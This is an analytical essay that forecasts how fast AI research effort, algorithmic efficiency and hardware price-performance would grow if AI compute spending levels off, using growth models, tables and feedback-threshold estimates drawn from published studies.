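Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one, which lets the small model learn abilities that would otherwise take far more compute. *The Price of Progress* counts distillation as part of algorithmic progress and gives no separate figure for it. The paper suggests distillation as one reason prices fell 31x a year for the highest science scores but only 1.7x for the lowest.

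Once a small model has learned most of what it can from a larger one, further gains from distillation require a better large model. If compute plateaus and training runs stop growing, better large models will arrive less often.

### Why frontier research gets cheaper more slowly

A laboratory that wants the best available AI researcher gains little when last year's model gets cheaper. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the highest-scoring model on a test rose 3x to 18x a year. This can happen even while tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the cost of the best score rises tenfold.

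At a constant cost, scores on science questions improved only about half as fast, so much of the progress came from spending more on each answer. The effect of higher spending was much smaller for mathematics and software, so rising costs don't explain all progress at the frontier. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to test could match what a $1.00 model had achieved three months earlier.

Tests also probably overstate how well a small model can replace a large one. Test questions are short and have known answers, while research takes many steps and often has no known answer to check against. A small model trained on a large model's output may match the large model's test scores without being able to do the same research.

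The price of running a model of a given ability will matter more once AI can do nearly all research, because laboratories could run more copies of a model that is good enough, even if a better one costs more. If the pattern in Roodman's data holds, the cost of such a model would fall very fast at first and then more slowly. The slower rate, about 3x a year after adjusting for hardware, is the better starting point for projecting costs over a plateau that lasts decades.

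### How much did past progress depend on growing compute?

Even 3x a year may be too high an estimate of algorithmic progress during a compute plateau, because algorithms improved that fast while research inputs were growing rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew 2x to 3x a year from 2023 to 2025. The world's AI compute grew about 3.3x a year, and training compute for the largest models grew about 5x a year.

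In the idea production function, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency equals λ/β times the growth rate of research inputs. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the only important input. Under that assumption, if experiment compute grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency will also grow half as fast in the long run.

They applied this to the time horizon, a measure of AI ability from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, it depends on both algorithms and training compute, so halving the growth of all research and training compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. When they included human researchers, whose numbers kept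 growing, the time horizon's growth fell by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as a simple extrapolation suggests. Systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the extrapolation suggests.

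One test of part of the model compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. Across most of the range, a given percentage increase in training compute went with a similar percentage increase in time horizon, as the model predicts. The trend flattened somewhat among the largest language models, which would make the delays longer.

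This test supports the link between training compute and ability, but not the assumption that better algorithms require more experiments. Compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency all grew steadily over the same years, so the data would look much the same if algorithms had improved only because more people worked on them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, predicts that compute limits would slow progress only somewhat, because companies would put more effort into algorithms.

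### Can more researchers replace experiments?

If researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by designing them better, algorithms could keep improving quickly with little new compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily research labour and compute can substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

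Their two models produced opposite results. In the first, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour and compute can easily replace each other. When compute got cheaper, companies bought so much more that compute's share of research spending rose. In the second model, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, but companies kept paying for them. The elasticity in this model was about zero, which means extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

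The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption holds the number of frontier-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Josh You's breakdown of OpenAI's spending suggests a very different ratio, with final training runs taking only 10% of the company's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments taking the other 90%.

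### Do experiments also become more efficient?

In reply to the compute objection, Tom Davidson of Forethought has argued that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose a laboratory has a million units of compute for experiments and its largest training run takes 100,000, so it can run ten experiments of that size. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the laboratory can train models as good as its previous best with 10,000 units each, and so run a hundred experiments without any new chips.

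The reply is weaker if experiments have to be as large as the newest models' training runs. After the same improvement, the laboratory would still use 100,000 units for its largest run and get a better model. If each experiment also needs 100,000 units, the laboratory can still run only ten. Whitfill and Wu explain in a footnote that better algorithms help training and experiments equally, so the number of frontier-size experiments doesn't change.

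However, the field's history suggests that researchers don't need a growing number of frontier-size experiments. Compute for the largest training runs grew about 5x a year, faster than the 4.1x growth in OpenAI's total capacity over 2024 and 2025. If other labs were similar, the number of frontier-size experiments they could run probably fell. Algorithms kept improving anyway. At a plateau, training runs would also grow more slowly, so the number of these experiments need not fall further.

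Small experiments can often replace large ones. If researchers can predict the result of a large training run from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. But work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that researchers who rely on small experiments could miss the most valuable ideas. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest at small scale and became very large only at a scale that small experiments don't reach, so researchers with little compute might have dismissed the transformer.

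Davidson's reply therefore makes it unlikely that algorithms would stop improving when compute growth slows. But it doesn't show that they would keep improving at 3x a year, because experiments are only one of the inputs that have been growing fast.

### Three growth factors for a plateau

For a rough forecast, we can combine compute and labour in one formula. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI that give labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third, with a λ/β of 0.95. Using continuously compounded rates,

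growth of algorithmic efficiency = 0.95 × (1/3 × growth of experiment compute + 2/3 × growth of research labour)

If compute grows 3.3x a year and research labour 2.5x, as they have recently, the formula gives algorithmic progress of 2.6x a year, a little below the measured 3x. Suppose instead that compute spending plateaus as a share of the economy, the economy grows 3% a year, and hardware price-performance improves 1.3x a year. Experiment compute then grows about 1.34x a year, and the rate of algorithmic progress depends mainly on how fast research labour grows.

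| Case | Growth of research labour | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.04x a year | 1.1x a year | 24 years |
| Middle | 1.34x a year | 1.3x a year | 9 years |
| High | 2.5x a year | 2x a year | 3 years |

In the low case, the number of people improving algorithms grows only as fast as human research effort in general, and AI adds little. Such slow progress is also plausible because much of the past gain depended on larger training runs, and some improvements have a fixed limit. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that if a program already uses half of a chip's potential speed, engineers can make it at most twice as fast.

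The middle case assumes that research labour grows as fast as compute. This is reasonable if AI does most of the research, since AI researchers run on the same chips, but it leaves out the extra researchers that better algorithms would make possible. The middle case gives the same result as the compute-only model of Whitfill and colleagues, because the weights on labour and compute don't matter when both grow at the same rate.

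A separate estimate gives a similar result. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli estimates that running efficiency grows 1.07 times as fast as research inputs, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If inputs grow 1.34x a year, efficiency grows about 1.4x a year, with a range of 1.1x to 2.1x across the interval.

Algorithmic progress would slow gradually, so the first years of a plateau could bring considerably more progress than later ones. If algorithms were improving 3x a year and the growth of research inputs suddenly dropped to 1.34x a year, the idea production function with λ = 3/4 implies that algorithmic improvement would fall to about 2x a year after one year and 1.45x a year after five.

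The high case requires research labour to keep growing as fast as AI companies' staff has grown recently. Companies can't hire people at that rate for decades, so AI would have to supply the growth, and its work would have to make up for the slower growth in experiments. Even then, algorithms would improve more slowly than they do now. Research labour would have to grow nearly 5x a year to keep algorithms improving 3x a year.

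## How fast would AI research effort grow once spending only keeps pace with the economy?

If spending on compute levelled off as a share of the economy, and AI could already do nearly all research, AI research effort would probably grow about 1.8x a year. That is far more than the 5% a year needed to keep technological progress at its present pace, but slightly less than the 1.9x a year needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. Momentum from the boom could make up the difference for the first ten years.

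### Multiplying the three factors

At a spending plateau, if the share of compute that runs AI researchers stays constant,

growth of AI research effort = economic growth × growth of hardware price-performance × growth of algorithmic efficiency

The next table assumes that the economy grows 3% a year, excluding inflation because the price-performance figures also exclude it. Most rows assume that hardware improves 1.37x a year, which is near the top of the plausible range for the 2030s, so the chip stock grows 1.41x a year (1.03 × 1.37). The last column shows how fast technology would eventually advance compared with today, using the baseline idea production function (λ = 3/4, β = 2.4).

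| Hardware | Algorithms | AI research effort | Holds today's pace (1.05x)? | Century in a decade (1.9x)? | Eventual pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | no gain | 1.13x a year | yes | no | 3 times today's |
| 1.37x | no gain | 1.41x | yes | no | 9 times |
| 1.37x | 1.3x | 1.8x | yes | just short | 15 times |
| 1.37x | 1.5x | 2.1x | yes | yes | 19 times |
| 1.37x | 3x | 4.2x | yes | yes | 36 times |

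Even the lowest growth rate in the table is well above 5% a year. Research effort would grow by less than 5% a year only if hardware and algorithms together improved by less than 2% a year.

A century of progress in a decade requires algorithms to improve at least 1.35x a year (1.9 ÷ 1.41), slightly more than the 1.3x that seems likely at a plateau. This threshold is approximate because it depends on how fast hardware improves. If hardware improved just 1.2x a year, algorithms would have to improve 1.54x. Better chips alone are unlikely to be enough. The upper end of Epoch AI's confidence interval for recent price-performance growth is 1.66x a year. At that rate, research effort would grow 1.71x a year without better algorithms, which is less than the required 1.9x.

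Growth in the second row falls short of 1.9x a year, but progress eventually reaches nine times today's pace because the 1.9x includes the initial climb in effort. At parity, AI has only doubled total research effort, and a tenfold pace takes about 21 times today's effort. Once effort is that high, growth of about 1.5x a year is enough to sustain the tenfold pace. At 1.41x a year from parity, the first decade would bring about 32 years of normal progress, and later decades would approach 86. Progress that fast would also speed up the economy, which the table doesn't account for, but even economic growth of 10% a year would raise the growth of the chip stock only from 1.41x to 1.51x.

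*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes a similar calculation with more optimistic numbers. It multiplies 1.5x a year for hardware by 3x a year for algorithms and rounds the result down to 4x. At that rate, AI work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if investment stopped growing. With hardware at 1.37x and algorithms at 1.3x, the same work would still cost about $3 million after ten years. Almost all the difference comes from algorithms, and the 3x figure comes from years when compute was growing fast. The paper warns that costs may fall more slowly if most useful work needs larger models.

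For training compute, *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives almost the same growth rate. It estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has grown 3.55x a year while their cost has grown 2.35x. If funding stopped growing, only the 1.4x a year from better price-performance would remain. The essay projects that training systems will become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4x a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Letting budgets grow 3% a year with the economy would shorten that wait by less than two years.

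A commenter on the essay instead expects growth of 1.56x a year, the product of 1.3x growth in chip production and a 1.2x improvement in the chips. Once spending plateaus, though, production can grow 1.3x a year only if the price per unit of chip area falls by about 21% a year. Shrinking profit margins could allow that for a few years, but after ten years the price would have to be a tenth of its original level.

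### The first years of a plateau

The chip stock would keep growing faster than 1.41x a year for several years, because purchases at the end of a boom are large compared with the existing stock. This would happen, for example, if spending had been growing 1.6x a year and suddenly slowed to 1.03x, while hardware kept improving 1.37x a year and 20% of the stock left service each year.

During the boom, both purchases and the stock grow 2.19x a year (1.6 × 1.37). If the stock is 100 units when the boom ends, it was 45.6 units a year earlier. Of those, 36.5 are still in service at the end of the boom, so buyers added 63.5 units in its last year. In the following year, 80 of the 100 units remain in service and buyers add 89.6 more (63.5 × 1.41). The stock grows 1.70x, to 169.6 units.

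| Year | Growth of purchases | Growth of the chip stock |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of the boom | 2.19x | 2.19x |
| First year of the plateau | 1.41x | 1.70x |
| Second | 1.41x | 1.55x |
| Third | 1.41x | 1.48x |
| Fifth | 1.41x | 1.43x |
| Long run | 1.41x | 1.41x |

The stock ends up about 47% larger than if its growth had dropped to 1.41x a year immediately, a difference equal to a little over a year of growth at that rate. How fast purchases grew during the boom makes little difference. If they had been growing 2.5x a year, as they have recently, the stock would grow 1.76x in the first year of the plateau and 1.57x in the second.

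Spending will probably slow over several years, partly because large projects take so long. Meta's Hyperion data centre, for example, has a lead time of four to five years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If spending growth fell from 1.6x to 1.45x, 1.3x, 1.15x and finally 1.03x in successive years, the stock would end up about twice as large as after a sudden drop, but its long-run growth would still be 1.41x.

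Algorithmic progress would also slow gradually, from 3x a year to about 2x after one year and 1.45x after five. It may slow less than that. The idea production function behind the 2x and 1.45x figures implies that if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in little more than one year. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that it would take two or three years.

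In the first ten years after a sudden slowdown in spending, the chip stock would still grow 46-fold and algorithms would still improve about 80-fold, because both have momentum. Together, these would increase AI research effort about 3,800-fold, or 2.3x a year on average. If AI effort equalled human effort at the start, the baseline idea production function implies about 110 years of normal progress in that decade. If growth had instead dropped immediately to 1.8x a year, the decade would bring only about 66 years of progress.

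But 110 years is near the optimistic end. If algorithms have to become four times as efficient to halve the cost of running a model, the total falls to about 70 years. If the cost instead falls in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, but laboratories and equipment don't grow, the total is about 65 years. If the spending plateau began at parity, its first decade would therefore probably bring about 65 to 100 years of progress.

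### Is the conservative case a plateau?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a conservative scenario that resembles a spending plateau, in which training runs have stopped growing. Each year, algorithms improve 2.5x and inference compute doubles, so AI research effort grows 5x a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would produce more than three hundred years' worth of technological progress in that decade.

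The scenario's assumptions are conservative about training but not about spending. If hardware improves 1.37x a year, doubling inference compute every year requires spending on it to grow 1.46x a year. That spending would not plateau, and after ten years its share of the economy would be about 33 times as large as at the start. If all AI investment, now about 0.6% of world output, grew at that rate for ten years, it would reach about a fifth of world output. Results from Epoch AI's GATE model suggest that such spending could be worthwhile if AI replaced most human work.

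Moving chips from training to inference could supply part of the growth. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* reports that the two now receive comparable amounts of compute. If each started with half, training compute stayed constant, and total compute grew 1.41x a year, inference compute would grow 1.8x in the first year and 1.6x in the second, before slowing towards 1.41x. The shift could at most double inference compute relative to an even split, which equals only one year of the growth that the conservative scenario assumes will continue for ten years.

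If compute grows 1.41x a year instead of the scenario's 2x, AI research effort grows 3.5x a year instead of 5x. That is still nearly twice the required 1.9x, so a spending plateau alone doesn't overturn the conclusion that AI could drive a century of progress in a decade. Slower algorithmic progress is a bigger threat to that conclusion. Algorithms would probably improve by much less than the assumed 2.5x a year, because training runs would no longer grow and compute for experiments would grow only 1.41x a year. If algorithms improved 1.3x a year, AI research effort would grow 1.8x, slightly less than required.

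Later in the same paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a much larger increase of ten-billion-fold over ten years "if compute scaling halts" and algorithms slow somewhat. That is 10x a year, twice the rate in their conservative scenario, which gives a ten-million-fold increase. If inference compute stopped growing, algorithms alone would have to supply the whole 10x a year, so the ten-million-fold figure is the better guide to what they consider a cautious case.

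### If the plateau comes before parity

The calculations so far assume that AI can do nearly all research when spending levels off. If it can't, total research effort grows much more slowly, because AI effort may still be small compared with human effort, and because models may be unable to do some of the work however many copies run.

The next table shows how long the size gap alone would take to close, assuming that AI can do every research task and that human research effort grows 4% a year.

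| Growth of AI research effort | Years to parity from 1% of human effort | Years to parity from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13x | 54 | 27 |
| 1.41x | 15 | 8 |
| 1.8x | 8 | 4 |
| 2.1x | 6 | 3 |
| 4.2x | 3 | 2 |

If spending levelled off while AI effort was still at 1% of parity, AI effort would grow 1.8x a year and take about twice as long to reach parity as it would if it kept tripling every year.

However, a shortage of chips may not be the main obstacle. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute alone could run about 20 million expert-level AI researchers (plausibly 2 million to 200 million) if such models need no more compute to run than today's. A single company might therefore have enough chips to match the world's ten million human researchers. AI research effort is much smaller than this because few of those chips do research and models still can't do much of the work.

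Running more copies of an AI can't fully make up for the abilities it lacks, because the tasks that only people can do come to limit research. Better abilities aren't enough without more efficiency either. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better abilities raise the limit on what AI could contribute but don't supply the AI researchers needed to reach it.

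Abilities would also improve more slowly at a plateau. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the growth rate of AI's time horizon is proportional to that of compute, and at OpenAI the two rates have been nearly equal. If compute growth slowed to 1.41x a year, the time horizon would therefore double about every two years instead of every seven months. Going from tasks that take a person a working day to tasks that take a working month would require almost nine years instead of two and a half. The most difficult abilities would be delayed longest, because more of the progress towards them would come after the slowdown. The model assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress in algorithms, so it is less reliable once AI does much of that research.

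A plateau before parity would hurt the prospect of a century in a decade far more than the prospect of steady progress. If AI could only ever do the tasks that now take up 90% of researchers' time, it could raise research output at most tenfold. Even if the number of human researchers stopped growing, that tenfold rise could supply 5% annual growth in research effort for 47 years. But a century in a decade requires at least a 600-fold rise, so it would be impossible until AI could do nearly all the remaining tasks.

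It is hard to say whether the plateau or parity will come first. Spending will probably begin to level off between 2028 and the early 2030s. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely by 2045 and could arrive well before 2035, while training runs are still short of their power limits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects investment and computing power to the end of the decade, but says that such trends can't predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task. Forecasts of a plateau have also been wrong before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned before the release of ChatGPT that growth in computing for AI would soon slow and might already be slowing, but the largest boom so far followed.

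### If spending falls

A fall in spending doesn't necessarily shrink the number of AI researchers, because buyers keep most of the chips they already have. In the example of a sudden slowdown, 80 of the 100 units in service at the end of the boom are still in service a year later. Spending would have to fall by 77% in a single year for new purchases to add fewer than the 20 units lost.

If spending instead halved in one year and then grew 3% a year, the stock would still grow 1.24x in the first year, 1.30x in the second and 1.34x in the third, gradually returning to 1.41x a year. In the long run, the stock would be about half as large as if spending had levelled off without falling first, which would put it about two years behind.

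If spending kept falling year after year, the long-run growth rate would also fall. If spending shrank by 10% a year and hardware still improved 1.37x a year, the stock of compute would grow 1.23x a year. Spending could shrink by up to 23% a year before the stock's growth fell below 5% a year. If hardware improved only 1.1x a year, that limit would be just under 5%. Both limits would be higher if algorithms kept improving, but a long decline in spending would also leave chipmakers and AI companies with less money to improve hardware and algorithms.

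Spending is also more likely to fall if AI turns out to be poor at research. Investors would have good reason to cut back if AI revenue had stalled because models couldn't do difficult work, but little reason if AI systems were doing the work of millions of scientists and their owners could charge for it. A forecast that treats falling spending and poor research ability as independent will therefore underestimate the chance of both.

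## Can AI research itself keep hardware and algorithms improving?

The plateau forecasts so far assume that hardware and algorithms improve at fixed rates. But researchers produce those improvements, and each one makes the next harder to find. If AI systems do the research, better chips and algorithms also make it possible to run more of them to look for the next improvement. This feedback is probably strong enough to keep technological progress at its present pace until chips and algorithms approach their limits. A much faster pace would require feedback above a higher threshold, and estimates of the feedback for software fall on both sides of it.

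### How the feedback works

Efficiency here means the number of effective AI researchers that a dollar of compute supports, so both chips and algorithms contribute to it. Let *r* be the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1% increase in cumulative research effort, the total done so far. When research effort grows at a steady rate *n*, the cumulative total eventually grows at *n* too, and efficiency grows at *r* × *n*.

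At a spending plateau, the compute budget grows at the economy's rate, *g*. Research effort is the budget multiplied by efficiency, so

*n* = *g* + *r* × *n*

which rearranges to

*n* = *g*/(1 − *r*)

Suppose *g* is 3% and *r* is 0.5. The growing budget increases research effort by 3%, which raises efficiency by 1.5%. That allows 1.5% more research, which raises efficiency by another 0.75%, and so on until research effort has grown by 6%. With *r* at 0.8, the total is 15%. With *r* at 1 or more, each gain leads to another at least as large, so there is no steady rate, and growth accelerates until it reaches a limit.

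If constant shares of research go to chips and to algorithms, *r* is the sum of the returns in the two fields, because extra research improves both and the improvements multiply. The sum could therefore pass the threshold even if neither field's return did alone.

To hold progress at today's pace, research effort has to grow 4% or 5% a year, which requires an *r* of only 0.25 to 0.4. Sustaining growth of 1.8x a year, the central forecast for a plateau, requires an *r* of about 0.95. With a lower *r*, research effort could still grow 1.8x a year at first, because efficiency would be improving quickly when the plateau began, but its growth would then slow. The next table gives solutions to the equations for a plateau that starts at 1.8x a year.

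| *r* | Growth of research effort in the long run | Growth after ten years | Total rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06x a year | 1.14x a year | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.16x | 1.4x | 70-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.35x | 1.6x | 200-fold |
| 0.95 | 1.8x | 1.8x | 430-fold |
| 1.0 | keeps accelerating | 2.2x | 1,100-fold |

With *r* at 1.2, the same equations give infinite research effort after about nine years. That is impossible, so some limit must slow growth before then. In the baseline case, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise at least 600-fold, so *r* would have to be close to 1 without extra momentum from the boom.

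### Estimating the returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known estimate of *r* for AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask whether progress would speed up if AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips.

They illustrate the threshold with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one researcher. After two papers, efficiency doubles, and the same chips can run two. If the second doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months, and if the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before.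 Any number of doublings would then fit into eight months.

One can estimate *r* from real data by dividing the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of efficiency. If effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency every 8 months, *r* is 1.5. Eth and Davidson rely on a more careful version of this calculation by Epoch AI, which measures effort by the number of researchers in each field.

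| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn a task) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for problems in formal logic | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, where the 90% range for *r* is 0.8 to 2.4. They also mention a preliminary analysis in which *r* for language models was at least as high. After allowing for the fixed stock of chips, they lower their estimate of *r* to between 0.5 and 2, and put the chance of accelerating progress at 30% to 60%.

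Progress could be fast even below the threshold. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still become about 30 times as good in a little under a year.

Estimates from AI companies are also close to 1. Whitfill and colleagues cite a ratio of 0.95 for OpenAI, and Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for running efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

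All of these figures describe a loop in which AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure the present loop, in which people still do much of the research, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but even if it were accurate, it would be only 9% per point, or a little under 0.6 on the same scale as *r*. The loop seems to be getting stronger, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

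### What Moore's law implies for hardware

The record for chips gives a much higher *r*. In Bloom and colleagues' data, transistor density grew 35% a year while research effort grew 6.8%, so *r* is about 5. Counting only research at Intel and AMD, which grew fastest, still gives an *r* of about 2.6. Computing power per dollar has improved at nearly the same rate as density. Leaving out the one-time gain from specialised circuits and 16-bit arithmetic reduces its *r* to about 3, if research effort kept growing at 6.8%.

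In the past, people did the research that improved chips, and better chips didn't produce more people, so progress wasn't explosive. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a 1985 thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff in which the researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with speed becoming infinite after four years.

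An *r* of 5 can't last as chips approach their physical limits. Today's chip technology may have a 207-fold gain in energy efficiency left. If *r* stayed at 5, achieving that gain would take about three times as much research as people have ever done on chips. AI researchers could do that much research quickly, and *r* for this technology would then fall to zero. Before that, *r* would probably decline gradually, as each remaining improvement became smaller or harder to manufacture.

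Hardware research also takes more than thinking, because engineers have to make and test prototypes, and new factories take years to build. Ord points out that Moore's law has required growing amounts of capital as well as labour. AI could improve chip designs for existing factories sooner, but manufacturers would still have to make the new chips and data centres install them before they could run more AI researchers.

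Over a plateau that lasts decades, these delays matter less than the size of the remaining gains. Hardware needs to add only about 0.4 to *r* to sustain today's pace of progress without help from software, and it has historically added several times that.

### How reliable are the software estimates?

The number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort because researchers also gained access to more computing power. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months, or 2.5x a year, so an *r* of 1.4 implies that effort grew about 1.9x a year. If effort grew 3x a year once the computing power used for experiments is included, *r* was only about 0.8. *r* could also have been above 1.4 if the average researcher became less able as the field expanded.

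Cunningham and colleagues include compute as well as staff in their measure of effort, but they had to guess how much companies spend on each. Their result also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If effort triples every year, progress of 2.5x a year gives an *r* of 0.8, and progress of 10x a year gives an *r* of 2.1.

More years of data may not settle the matter. Effort and efficiency have both grown at fairly steady rates, so a decade of observations gives little more than one ratio for each field. Four of the five central estimates in the table are above 1, but they aren't fully independent, because researchers in all five fields benefited from faster computers. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition also covers only the efficiency of training models, not of running them.

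Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed amount of compute for experiments could slow progress, but they argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs and that AI researchers could also save compute in other ways. These researchers could catch errors before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on prompting and fine-tuning, which need little compute, and rely more on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

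Their main concession is that researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of computing. With a fixed stock of chips there would be no new scales, and returns might diminish faster than we would expect from the record. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they need more training compute than is available, after which AI stops improving. But they suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If researchers expected it to stay constant, they would have reason to look for different algorithms.

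This objection is weaker if spending plateaus than if the stock of compute is fixed, which is the case Eth and Davidson consider, because compute would still grow as long as chips kept getting cheaper. Chan and colleagues suggest that a shortage of training data could also slow progress, and cheaper chips wouldn't directly fix that.

Training takes time as well, often several months for a leading model. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months.

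Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could keep shortening the loop in this way. He proves that AI ability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every round took at least a week, growth could still be faster than any exponential, but never infinite. A minimum training time is therefore a good argument against a literal singularity, but a weak one against the much slower growth needed for steady progress.

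AI could also be good at only some kinds of software research, especially those where results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could speed up progress only temporarily. For example, two processes might each use half the compute an AI researcher needs. If AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double, however high the returns are at first.

### When would growth become explosive?

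Growth economists disagree about whether automated research would lead to explosive growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research fields that improve one another and an economy that funds more research as it grows. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors is enough to produce a singularity within six years. This fits the estimates of *r*, because if software alone is close to the threshold, a small contribution from elsewhere can bring the total above it.

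Other economists expect that tasks AI can't speed up will hold growth back. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises recent models by Charles Jones, alone and with Christopher Tonetti, in which these "weak links" slow or prevent an acceleration. Davidson and colleagues also include bottlenecks, but find that these don't change the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly AI will learn to do the last tasks. The rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI completes favours the view that this will happen sooner. However, it is weak evidence about the tasks hardest to automate, and just one of those could limit overall progress.

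Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that most of these models implausibly assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Its reason is that only so much research can run in parallel. If that is right, *r* would fall as AI researchers multiplied, and estimates from periods with far fewer researchers would be too high. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but argues that the usual evidence for one is weaker than it seems.

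Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, in which AI helps to make more chips. These rough figures are judgements rather than measurements. The 50% figure for software seems reasonable, because most estimates of *r* are close to 1 and the main objections would lower those estimates.

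### The slower loop through the economy

The calculations above hold economic growth at 3% a year, but faster research would eventually speed up economic growth. A constant share of output would then buy more compute each year. Each extra percentage point of economic growth adds 1/(1 − *r*) points to the growth of research effort, which is two points when *r* is 0.5 and five when it is 0.8.

In the baseline idea production function, each 1% of growth in research effort eventually adds about 0.31% to the growth of technology. As businesses buy more machines to go with the better technology, output grows by roughly half as much again, or 0.47%. If the population grows 1% a year and people remain necessary for production,

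*g* = 1% + 0.47 × *n*

Combining this with *n* = *g*/(1 − *r*) gives

*n* = 1%/(0.53 − *r*)

The economic loop therefore lowers the threshold for acceleration from an *r* of 1 to about 0.53, but it works very slowly, whereas a round of the software loop could take months. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and research effort grows 6% a year instead of the usual 4%. That eventually raises economic growth from 3% to 3.8%, which raises the growth of research effort to 7.6%, and so on. In the first round alone, technological progress takes about 20 years to get halfway to its new pace, and businesses then need more time to invest.

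Cunningham and colleagues also expect economic loops to be slower, and the evidence so far supports this. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who on average expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over three years. If the whole economy grew by that much, spending a constant share of it on compute would buy less than 0.3% more compute each year. AI companies' own revenue can pay for more chips much sooner, but if that raises AI's share of the economy, spending hasn't plateaued.

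The economic loop would matter most after chips and algorithms had reached their limits. With *r* at zero, research effort could grow only as fast as the economy, and 3% a year would be too slow to sustain today's pace of technological progress. As progress slowed, economic growth would slow too, until research effort and output were both growing at about 1.9% a year.

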